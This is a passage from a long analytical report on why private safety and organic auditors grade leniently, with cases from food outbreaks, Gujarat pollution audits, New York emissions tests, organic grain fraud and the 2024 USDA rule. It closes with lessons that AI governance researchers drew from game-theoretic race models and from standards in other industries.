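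Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, called the arrangement an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest". He also said that AIB had contacted the plant in December 2008, during the outbreak, and then rated it "superior" again. AIB denied this. Its representative told Food Engineering that the message only proposed a date for an audit in early 2009, and that the company went out of business before it could take place.

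The auditor's fee doesn't explain everything that went wrong. By AIB's account, inspectors from Georgia's agriculture department visited in October 2008, after the first illnesses, and reported only minor violations. Peanut Corporation had not chosen those inspectors and could not replace them. Any inspector may miss contamination during a short visit, especially if the owner hides test results.

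### Jensen Farms

Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, hired the auditing company Primus Labs, which gave the job to a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety. In July 2011 Bio Food Safety inspected the building where the farm washed and packed its melons. It gave the farm 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating, the same rating as the year before. About two months later, a listeria outbreak from the farm's cantaloupes came to light. Meat+Poultry reported that by January 2012 the outbreak had sickened 146 people in 28 states and killed 30 of them, and that one woman had miscarried.

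Officials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited the farm after the outbreak and found listeria in 13 samples from the equipment and melons. Dirty water had pooled around the machinery, some of the equipment was hard to clean, and the wash water contained nothing to kill bacteria. According to Just Food, the auditor had also noticed several major and minor deficiencies but had still given the farm a score of 96%.

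Staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce interviewed everyone involved in the Listeria cantaloupe outbreak and wrote an eight-page report. According to Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, the farm's owners, the distributor, the auditing company and the subcontractor all blamed one another. The staff found that the auditor had not considered the FDA's July 2009 draft guidance on handling melons. CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* quotes the defence that "guidelines are opinions" whereas regulations are law. The FDA had no specific regulations on cantaloupe processing, but its officials said the farm could have prevented the outbreak by following the guidance.

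Part of the fault therefore lay in the standard, because even a strict and independent auditor using the same questions might have given the farm a high mark. An auditing company representative told the investigators that audits were not meant to help clients improve their food safety, according to Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). Yet retailers often relied on these audits to make sure the food they bought was safe. The FDA did not regulate domestic auditors, so it did not check whether their audits deserved that trust.

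### Choosing among certifiers

*Choosing Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2019) examines how often suppliers look for lenient auditors, which two disasters are not enough to show. It uses data on food manufacturers certified under the British Retail Consortium's safety standard. Many private certifiers inspect factories against this standard, and each factory can choose among them. Certifiers grade each audit. In the United States between 2011 and 2015, 85% of the grades were A, the highest available, according to a summary by the AAEA, an association of agricultural economists.

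Bar and Zheng measured how lenient a certifier would look to a manufacturer by the share of high grades it had given in the months before the manufacturer's audit. Manufacturers were more likely to choose certifiers with a higher share. They also preferred nearby certifiers and tended to return to the one they had used the year before.

A certifier may give many A grades because its clients are cleaner, so the measure does not prove that anyone graded too generously. But if manufacturers choose certifiers by their past grades, a certifier that marks a factory down risks losing future clients, even if the mark is fair. In an earlier version of their paper, *Leniency and Loyalty in the Choice of Certifiers* (2016), Bar and Zheng conclude that choosing this way gives certifiers a reason to grade leniently. Manufacturers tend to stay with the same certifier, which makes shopping around less common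 but also means that a certifier that loses a client loses several years of fees.

In related work, the same economists found that factories received higher grades where more certifiers competed nearby, according to a summary by the trade body British Glass. This would happen if certifiers competed by being lenient, but also if they opened offices near well-run factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

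Telling whether a good grade reflects a clean factory or a lenient auditor requires a second measurement that neither the factory nor its auditor can influence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that included such a measurement, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

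In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

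Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors could hardly have taken all the required measurements for 24,000 rupees.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

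| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | the plant | the researchers, at random |
| Who paid | the plant | a central fund |
| Fee per audit | about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Unannounced re-checks | none that affected the auditor | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | none | in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, going to the plant soon after the auditor and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers used the results to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

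Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, where the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit when it was actually above. Many of the reported figures were only just below the limit, perhaps because a plant that barely passes attracts less attention than one that looks spotless. Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

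In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that it reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen it and did not pay it. The result is therefore not explained by more honest auditors being keener to join the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants at least once.

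### Why the parts worked together

A 2012 draft by Duflo and colleagues includes a model of the auditor's choice that resembles the compliance condition. Let *V* be the value of the auditor's future business, *q* the chance that the regulator discovers a false report and bars the auditor, and *L* the part of *V* that comes from being known as lenient. To get a false pass, a plant has to pay the auditor the normal fee plus

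*qV* − *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 100,000 rupees and *L* is 20,000. If *q* is 5%, the extra payment is −15,000 rupees, so the auditor will charge less for a false pass than for an honest report because the false pass helps it win other clients. If *q* rises to 30%, the auditor will want an extra 10,000 rupees. That may deter some plants, but a plant facing a fine of 50,000 rupees would still pay.

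If the fee comes from a central fund and does not depend on the result, the plant can reward a false pass only with a bribe. Without a bribe, the auditor will tell the truth as long as *qV* is greater than *L*, which in this example means a *q* above 20%. Random assignment also reduces *L*, because a reputation for leniency is worth little if plants cannot choose their auditor.

Every plant in the new system had a randomly assigned auditor, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks, so the researchers cannot tell how much each change contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus itself improved reporting further, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from randomly assigning the bonus.

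They give reasons to think the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, skip the measurements and take a bribe as well. With re-checks but no random assignment, a lenient auditor would still win more clients. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor would have little choice but to cut corners. The higher fee paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more than they earned under the old system, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have had to spend about 26,000 more to do the work properly.

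The result also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters and a law that required plants to be audited. A plant in a voluntary scheme could leave if its auditor was strict. Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had them, but a specialised field such as AI may not. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

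### Emissions tests at a fixed price

New York's vehicle emissions tests give a partial clue to what happens when the state fixes the fee but customers choose the inspector. The test costs about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, and drivers can go to any of thousands of private garages. Since garages can't compete on price, they compete on service, and many drivers mainly want their car to pass.

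*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor seems to have had about three times that effect.

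Busy areas might have higher pass rates because their cars are better maintained or their mechanics are better. Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, then looked for signs of cheating. One sign was that some testing centres did not have higher pass rates when other garages were nearby. These centres inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose.

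Another piece of evidence came from a difference in New York's rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but the car's computer then lists some of its self-checks as incomplete. New York allowed two incomplete checks for cars built between 1996 and 2000 but only one for newer cars, which made this trick much harder to use on the newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a difference that is hard to explain without cheating.

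Garages had good reason to worry about losing customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same one the next year, and repairs could bring in thousands of dollars. Garages in their first year of testing responded about four times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones did. New garages could not attract customers with a low introductory price, so a reputation for easy passes was one of the few ways they could compete.

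The state supervised them, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Leniency still persisted. Fixing the price removes the pressure to do a cheap inspection but not the pressure to please the customer, which random assignment in Gujarat was designed to remove. The two cases differ too much for a comparison to measure the effect of assignment, though both suggest that the customer's freedom to choose the inspector matters, as well as who pays.

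### What audits still catch

Defenders of private audits can reply that auditors find faults and suppliers fix them. Zheng and Bar (2023) report in *Certifier competition and audit grades* that factories get lower grades on average the first time they seek certification, which is consistent with audits leading them to improve. The British Retail Consortium requires a factory to correct the faults an auditor finds before it can be certified, whatever its grade. In a survey by Birkbeck, University of London, 80% of respondents said certification had improved the safety of their food, and 40% reported fewer recalls, according to Food Safety Magazine's *The Business Benefits of Food Safety Certification*.

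The survey is weak evidence, because companies that have paid for a certificate have reason to speak well of it. The rise in grades is more convincing, although grades could rise because a factory learns what its auditor looks for or switches to a more lenient auditor. An audit can improve hygiene and still be too lenient. In Gujarat, most readings under the old system were not false passes, but the false passes mattered because they protected plants that were breaking the law.

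The Jensen Farms audit found faults, but a buyer who saw "superior" and 96% had no reason to look further, so the faults did not reduce the farm's sales. Public grades have this weakness whenever almost everyone gets a high one. If 85% of factories have an A, the grade is little help in identifying which ones are likely to make people ill.

In a 2014 column, the lawyer Doering described a study that reached a similar view and advised food companies to test for microbes and employ people who could judge an audit report, because audits alone were never enough. After the cantaloupe outbreak, Primus Labs and the FDA told congressional investigators that retailers would start to require auditors to take samples from the places they inspected. A laboratory result leaves less room for leniency than an audit score, as long as the supplier cannot choose where the auditor takes the sample.

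### Whether reputation disciplines auditors

A more ambitious defence is that auditors have to protect their reputations, since a certificate from a discredited auditor is worthless. Kosher agencies are an example, because their symbols are on the package and their rivals depend on their work. But shoppers don't see the name of a food safety auditor, and the supplier who hires the auditor may want a lenient one.

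AIB's experience after the peanut outbreak, which killed nine people, suggests that a scandal may do only limited damage to an auditor's reputation. Congress and the national press criticised the company in March 2009. According to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*, a large food producer, the DeCoster egg business, still used AIB in June 2010 and received a "superior" rating, shortly before thousands of people fell ill with salmonella from DeCoster eggs. The blog is a fierce critic of AIB, and this one case does not prove that the company lost no clients.

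In Gujarat, a good reputation even seems to have been a disadvantage for auditors. Duflo and colleagues noted in a 2012 draft that many of the auditors the regulator thought best had reduced or closed their audit business and moved into environmental consulting. They could not do honest work at the prices plants would pay, and few plants wanted to pay more for a truthful report.

Large buyers can punish a bad auditor more easily than shoppers can, because they can refuse its certificates. Nestlé went further and sent its own inspectors. This costs the buyer money, while an audit that the supplier pays for costs it nothing directly. Before an outbreak, a supplier may have a clean record under either kind of audit, so a buyer that skips its own inspections will usually face no consequences.

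*Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* (Lytton, 2019) considers another source of pressure on auditors, lawsuits that hold careless ones responsible. In the model of the auditor's choice, an auditor who gave a false pass would then risk paying damages as well as losing future business. The threat would be strongest in cases like the peanut and cantaloupe outbreaks, where investigators could trace the illness to a plant and identify its auditor. It would be much weaker for a false organic or free-range certificate, because nobody falls ill and the buyer may never find out.

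## Organic grain fraud and the enforcement rule of 2024

Between 2010 and 2017, a Missouri farmer named Randy Constant sold millions of bushels of grain falsely described as organic. This kind of fraud causes no outbreak of illness that investigators could trace. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) cited his case and a series of fraudulent shipments from abroad when it tightened the checks on organic food in a rule that has applied since 19 March 2024.

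### Why grain was easy to fake

Organic grain looks the same as conventional grain but can cost two or three times as much, according to Pfankuch, a reporter for South Dakota News Watch. The first buyer, usually a business such as a feed mill, can't tell them apart any better than a shopper can, so it relies on the seller's organic certificate. The certificate shows that a farm has organic fields, but not that a particular truckload came from them.

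USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), the text of the new rule, illustrates the problem by tracing corn from a farm to a carton of eggs. A certified farm sends its corn to a grain elevator, which combines it with organic corn from nearby farms. A commodity trader buys the corn, hires a company to store it, and sells it through a broker to a grain supplier who never learns the trader's name. The supplier mixes it with imported corn and sells it to a feed mill, which sells chicken feed to an egg farm. Under the old rule, the trader, the storage company and the broker could operate without an organic certificate, so no certifier inspected their books.

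Penalties were also small. NPR's *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014) reported that USDA fined 19 farmers and food companies a total of $87,000 in 2013 for misusing the organic label, an average of about $4,600. The department was receiving about 200 complaints a year. NPR found little evidence that fraud was widespread, although Constant had by then been selling fake organic grain for about four years.

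### Randy Constant's grain

Constant had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri and told customers that his grain grew there. But some of it came from other farmers' non-organic fields, some came from certified fields sprayed with prohibited chemicals, and some was organic grain mixed with non-organic grain. He made many of the sales through Jericho Solutions, a brokerage he owned in Iowa.

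He sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90% of it falsely labelled, and admitted that the scheme involved at least $142 million in sales. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans, according to the Justice Department's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*. Most of the grain went to feed chickens and cattle, so farmers who had paid for organic feed sold meat that wasn't organic.

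Growing some crops on certified land helped the sellers hide the fraud by giving them genuine certificates to show customers, according to the charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America vs. Tom Brennan* (2018). Brennan, one of three Nebraska farmers who supplied Constant, pleaded guilty. In a related case, the Justice Department (2020) said that grain Constant bought from other farmers accounted for most of the losses.

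An early warning came in 2007, when Nevada Soy Products reported that a railcar of organic soybeans from Jericho had tested positive for genetically modified material. Its certifier complained to USDA, but the department never contacted the company and nothing came of the complaint, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. Jericho blamed mixing at Nevada Soy's own plant. "We had the paper trail," its representative said in ENN's *Contamination Incident Raises Concerns Over GMO Threat To Organic Industry*. The test did not prove fraud, because accidental mixing was possible, but it was a good reason to compare Jericho's sales with the harvests that supplied them.

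The later scheme ended only when buyers found genetically modified material in Constant's grain, according to Mark Kastel, an organic industry critic cited by St. Louis Public Radio. Testing for genetic modification can't expose every fake, because a farmer can spray synthetic pesticides on corn that isn't genetically modified.

In August 2019 a federal judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. The three Nebraska farmers received sentences of 3 to 24 months. Constant's penalty, *F* in the compliance condition, was very large, but it came only after he had collected the organic premium for seven years.

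A South Dakota case shows how little a seller could lose by being expelled from the organic programme. A grand jury accused a man there of selling $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds between 2012 and 2018. After USDA revoked the business's certificates, the people behind it set up new brokerage firms and continued. Brokers did not need certificates, so the department had none to revoke. Klein and Leffler's model of reputation assumes that a firm caught cheating cannot come back under a new name.

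### Soybeans that became organic at sea

In late 2016 a ship carried 36 million pounds of soybeans from Ukraine through Turkey to California. The beans had been fumigated with a pesticide and were priced as ordinary soybeans when the voyage began. By the time they arrived, the paperwork had been changed to list them as organic, which added about $4 million to their value, according to a Washington Post investigation excerpted in SEJ's *Massive Imports Of Corn And Soybeans Belie "Organic" Label*. That is about 11¢ a pound, or $6.67 for a 60-pound bushel.

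About 21 million pounds of the Ukrainian soybeans had already gone to customers by the time the fraud was discovered, mainly as feed for organic livestock. The Post found two other suspect cargoes. organic-market.info's *Fraud cases in the US* reported that one was 46 million pounds of corn from a Romanian company that had no organic certificate. In August 2017 the head of the organic programme, McEvoy (2017), confirmed in *Request for recommendation on improving oversight of imported organic products* that certain shipments of corn and soy from Turkey had carried fraudulent organic labels.

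USDA then scrutinized farms around the Black Sea more closely, comparing their harvests with expected yields and investigating suspicious shipments. At least 180 operations, or 60% of those in the region, lost their certification. The region's share of American organic grain and oilseed imports by value fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018.

India offers weaker evidence of the same problem. In 2021 USDA stopped accepting certifiers that an Indian government agency had accredited, because its audits repeatedly found their supervision inadequate. Of 4,023 Indian operations certified to the American standard in late 2020, only 1,471 remained certified after the deadline to switch to a USDA-accredited certifier. USDA suggests that the drop may indicate how much noncompliance there had been. But some farms may have complied with the standard and decided a new certificate wasn't worth the expense.

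### What honest growers lost

Fake organic grain adds to the supply and pushes the price down. Suppose, hypothetically, that organic corn sells for $8 a bushel and costs an honest farm $7.50 to grow, and that each additional 1% of supply lowers the price by 0.5%. Constant's actual share of 7% would then lower the price by 28¢ and cut the honest farm's profit from 50¢ a bushel to 22¢. Since *V* depends on that profit, one farmer's fraud also leaves his neighbours with less to lose by cheating.

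The loss that fraud caused American growers is hard to measure. A group of organic grain cooperatives estimated that American growers of organic corn and soybeans would lose more than $250 million between 2015 and 2017 (Common Dreams, 2017). The group was campaigning against imports, so it had reason to choose a high figure, and genuine organic imports would also have lowered the price. The Cornucopia Institute's *Impostor Imports* (2017) similarly links farmers' difficulties to the surge in grain from Turkey, Ukraine and other countries, without separating genuine organic grain from fraudulent grain. Still, if much of the Black Sea grain was fraudulent, it probably hurt American growers more than Constant did.

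### What the 2024 rule requires

The 2018 farm bill required several of the changes. USDA proposed the rule in 2020, published the final version in January 2023, and gave businesses until March 2024 to comply.

Most companies that buy, sell or handle organic products between the farm and the shop now need certification, even if they never touch the food. In the egg example, this covers the trader, the broker and any importer, and generally the elevator and the storage company. Trucks, trains and barges do not need certification, because the 1990 Act gives USDA no authority over transport. Warehouses that only store sealed packages are exempt, as are distributors that deal only in finished retail packages, because tampering with those packages is easier to spot. A broker who loses his certificate can no longer legally keep trading through another brokerage that has no certificate.

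Every organic import also needs an electronic certificate in the customs system, which had been optional since 2020. The certificate lets officials check where a product came from and whether the exporter is certified. The rule allows weekly or monthly certificates, so one certificate can cover more than one shipment, according to International Trade Today's *AMS to Require Certs for All Organic Imports* (2023).

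Certifiers must inspect every operation at least once a year and make unannounced visits to at least 5% of them. If certifiers visited only 5% and chose them at random, each operation could expect a surprise visit about once in twenty years, so the visits will do more good at the riskiest operations. During the annual inspection, the inspector must also compare the quantities coming in and going out (a "mass-balance audit") and trace products back to the previous certified business.

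The rule also applies to certifiers. Their inspectors must meet minimum qualifications and receive continuing training. Certifiers must tell USDA when they open an office, and the department can act against a single office rather than the whole organisation. They must also share information with one another and issue standard certificates from USDA's public database, which makes expired or forged certificates easier to detect.

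### Checking the quantities

An invented example shows how a quantity check works. A farm has 500 acres of certified organic corn in an area where corn normally yields 150 bushels an acre, and it has bought no organic corn.

| | Bushels |
|---|---|
| Organic corn in storage at the start of the year | 5,000 |
| Expected harvest, 500 × 150 | + 75,000 |
| Fed to the farm's own animals | − 2,000 |
| Left in storage at the end of the year | − 3,000 |
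| Expected sales | 75,000 |
| Actual sales as organic | 110,000 |
| Unexplained | 35,000 |

The farm would have needed a yield of 220 bushels an acre to grow all the corn it sold. An excellent season might explain part of the gap, but a yield of 180 bushels an acre would produce 90,000 bushels, leaving 20,000 unexplained. The inspector would then look for unrecorded purchases, missing deliveries or organic fields left off the farm's plan.

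If organic corn sells for $4 a bushel more than ordinary corn, the 35,000 bushels would bring in an extra $140,000. When USDA published the rule, the maximum civil penalty was $20,130 per violation. A farmer might still profit after paying the penalty for one violation, unless he also lost his certificate or prosecutors charged him with fraud.

The farmer could show the inspector invoices for only 75,000 bushels, but another inspector who visits the grain supplier will find the missing purchases in its records. The two certifiers can then compare figures. Under the old rule, tracing could stop at an uncertified trader. USDA argues that more thorough tracing would have exposed frauds like Constant's earlier. This seems plausible for the grain he bought from other farmers, since his own fields could not have produced nearly that much.

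### Costs and complaints

Using a 3% discount rate, USDA estimated that the rule would cost businesses an average of $19.3 million a year over fifteen years and produce benefits of $32.9 million a year. More than half of the cost falls on American businesses and the rest on foreign ones. The annual cost is about 0.03% of the $63 billion that Americans spent on organic products in 2021. The benefits are harder to estimate because nobody knows how much fraud there was.

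Most of the more than 1,500 public comments supported the proposal. Few commenters discussed costs in detail, though some warned that parts of the rule would take more than a year to put into practice. An average cost can also understate the burden on small firms. A broker who handles ten loads a year needs an inspection and a record system, just like one who handles a thousand, but has far fewer sales to pay for them.

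The rule keeps the 1990 Act's exemption for the smallest sellers, but inflation has narrowed it because the $5,000 threshold has never risen. Exempt farms can't use the USDA seal or supply ingredients for another company's organic food.

### Enforcement since 2024

By late 2026 USDA was comparing data from more than 3,500 import certificates a week with customs records, according to a department newsletter reprinted as The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026). More than 200 tariff codes for organic products help the department spot unusually large shipments or exports from countries that don't normally sell organic food.

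Between January and June 2026, USDA and customs officials blocked more than 417 metric tons of goods worth over $8.3 million, including soybean meal, flour, mangos, herbs and spices. They diverted another 62 tons from American ports. The blocked goods weighed about one-fortieth as much as the single Ukrainian soybean cargo of 2016. These figures don't show whether fraudsters have given up on shiploads of grain or officials are missing them.

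The department also sent inspectors to Uruguay to check whether the country had enough organic cattle to supply the $552 million of organic beef that the United States imported from it in 2025. The inspectors concluded that it did and found no major violations, though they told certifiers to improve their tracking of animals.

This work may have become harder to sustain. The watchdog group OrganicEye says that the organic programme had 57 employees at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, down from 85 a year earlier. These figures come second-hand from a blog post by Nass, *Ken Paxton, Texas AG, investigating grocery chains over spraying pesticide*, and OrganicEye is a frequent critic of the department. If they are right and staffing has not recovered, there are more than 60 new import certificates a week for every employee. Software can flag unusual certificates, but someone still has to investigate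 them.

Growers still worry about import fraud, which the Organic Farmers Association listed in February 2026 among the problems its members would raise with Congress (*Organic Farmers Travel to Washington D.C. to Advocate for Policy Changes*, 2026). In August a group of American beekeepers sued USDA, claiming that its regulations wrongly let foreign producers call their honey organic while preventing large-scale organic production at home (Adlin, 2026, *US Beekeepers Say USDA Mislabels 'Organic' Foreign Honey*). Their complaint is partly about what the standard allows, which better inspections would not change.

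### Fraud that leaves the books in balance

A quantity check catches a farm that sells more than it grew, but it can miss a farmer who uses prohibited chemicals on certified land, because his sales may match his harvest. Mark Haines, an Iowa man who pleaded guilty in April 2023, concealed his use of treated seed, which the organic rule prohibits. He received 33 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*. To find this kind of cheating, an inspector has to examine seed and chemical purchases, test samples, or arrive unannounced.

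Two dishonest businesses can also agree on the same false numbers. Constant owned both the farm operation and the brokerage that sold much of its grain, so he could have made their records match. To detect the fraud, someone would then have had to trace the grain back to the farmers who supplied him, or an honest certifier would have had to question how his fields produced so much.

For imports, USDA depends heavily on certifiers working far from its own staff. In August 2023 it oversaw 75 certifiers responsible for more than 45,000 farms and businesses worldwide, according to the USDA inspector general's report *National Organic Program* (2023). The new rule requires certifiers to check more and makes some omissions easier to discover, but businesses can still shop for a lenient certifier.

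## What AI researchers took from earlier standards, 2013 to 2026

In the 2010s, some researchers feared that developers of advanced AI would cut corners to save time, as the sellers of fake organic grain did to save money. No developer had yet published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, so these researchers worked from game theory and the records of other industries.

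### A race with no inspector

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

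A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an average cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

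*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses *s* = ½ and the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither has gained on the other, since each still wins half the time, and both would be twice as well off if both took full precautions.

Putting other values into the formulas in the paper gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Range of skill (µ) | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | All teams know all levels |
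|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls when teams differ more in skill, because a weaker team can then close less of the gap by dropping its precautions.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger rises when teams know more about one another's skill. When every team knows every skill level, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to publish more about their progress. But the researchers varied only what teams know about skill. They did not examine what happens if teams can inspect one another's precautions, which a certifier would help them do.

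The model also has a single finish line and no customers or regulator. A reader on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* objected that a system needs some safety to work in the real world. That is probably right, though the precautions that make a product useful may not prevent a disaster.

### When being careful pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treated the race between AI companies as a collective action problem. They argued that the companies would be better off if all of them were careful, but that each expects to do better by cutting corners. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged this may be wrong, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research.

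They also asked why drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make an established industry pay for more of the harm it causes. They expected all of these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators know little about how risky a system is, much of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, and a company can move to another country.

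Invented payoffs for one of two companies show how the problem works:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

The company gains 1 by cutting corners whatever its rival does, but if both cut corners, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both were careful. If customers leave a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful, that company gets 2 instead of 4. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then the better choice when 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one half.

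Askell and colleagues call this change "low advantage", and it is one of five conditions that favour cooperation. Another is high trust, meaning a higher *p*. The other three change the remaining payoffs, and in this example each would reduce the trust needed from one half to one third:

- a bigger shared upside, with 4 instead of 3 when both are careful
- lower exposure, with 0.5 instead of 0 for a careful company whose rival cuts corners
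- a worse shared downside, with 0.5 instead of 1 when both cut corners

A food certifier affects two of the five factors. Its inspections give honest farms a reason to trust their competitors, and its power to withdraw the label reduces the gain from cheating.

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can retaliate against a breach. But they also have to recognise the breach. Companies can be more or less careful, and Askell and colleagues note that unless an agreement is clear, nobody may know when a rival has broken it.

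Some AI researchers mention two American attempts at self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants, and experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and punish offenders.

OpenAI had already tried on its own to reduce rivals' exposure. In 2018 it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and no outside body would check whether it kept its word. In that respect the promise resembled an organic label that a farmer issues himself, which McCluskey called cheap talk.

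### Searching other industries for lessons

In May 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for short histories of standards that serve the public, in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (2023). He hoped the histories would help make AI safety standards work. In June 2024 he published links to about forty of them in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (2024). They cover nuclear safeguards, aviation, bank capital rules, drug development and doping controls in boxing. The list also includes green labels for timber and household products, but fair trade is the only food label.

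Karnofsky found the studies informative but published the list without the reflections he had hoped to write. The collection therefore shows where people looked for lessons but doesn't record which ones they agreed on.

*Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) compared four markets for audits and drew more definite conclusions. Faveri and Auld wrote it for a workshop at Carleton University in Ottawa, when Canada was considering an AI law that mentioned auditors but left their qualifications to later regulations.

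Since 2009 the European Union has let private schemes certify that biofuels meet its sustainability rules. It had approved seven schemes by 2011 and nineteen by 2014. The later schemes could set their standards at the legal minimum while competing with schemes that spent money on consulting a wide range of interested groups. This minimum kept standards from falling below the law but gave schemes no reason to exceed it. The EU later tightened supervision, with annual reports on audits from 2015 and, more recently, training for auditors.

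EU law lets companies and auditors use different criteria to assess risks to personal data, so a company can look for an easy assessment. In Canada, the privacy commissioner sets the criteria, and Faveri and Auld conclude that auditors there can undercut one another only on price. But price competition may still weaken audits. Auditors in Gujarat also had fixed rules, and many seem to have skipped measurements that their low fees didn't cover.

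The Canadian food case has a similar weakness. Rules that took effect in 2019 put about 50,000 food businesses under federal oversight and require most of them to have a written plan for controlling hazards. The food inspection agency sends its inspectors where it sees the most risk, and it counts a private safety certificate as a sign of lower risk. But it does little to control how private auditors work, so a lenient auditor could pass a factory and also make a government visit less likely.

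These judgements are about how the rules are built, because Faveri and Auld did not measure audit quality. For AI, they relied on the workshop's discussion. Some audit firms were turning down AI work or taking a long time over it. Participants disagreed about whether an AI audit should examine the system, its data, the company's policies or its compliance with the law. AI audits also lacked a pass mark. A few early AI auditors seemed to have avoided a race to the bottom, but only because each specialised in something different, such as bias or data. Some participants wanted to start with imperfect audits and improve them, and others warned that strict rules in a new market could drive out small firms.

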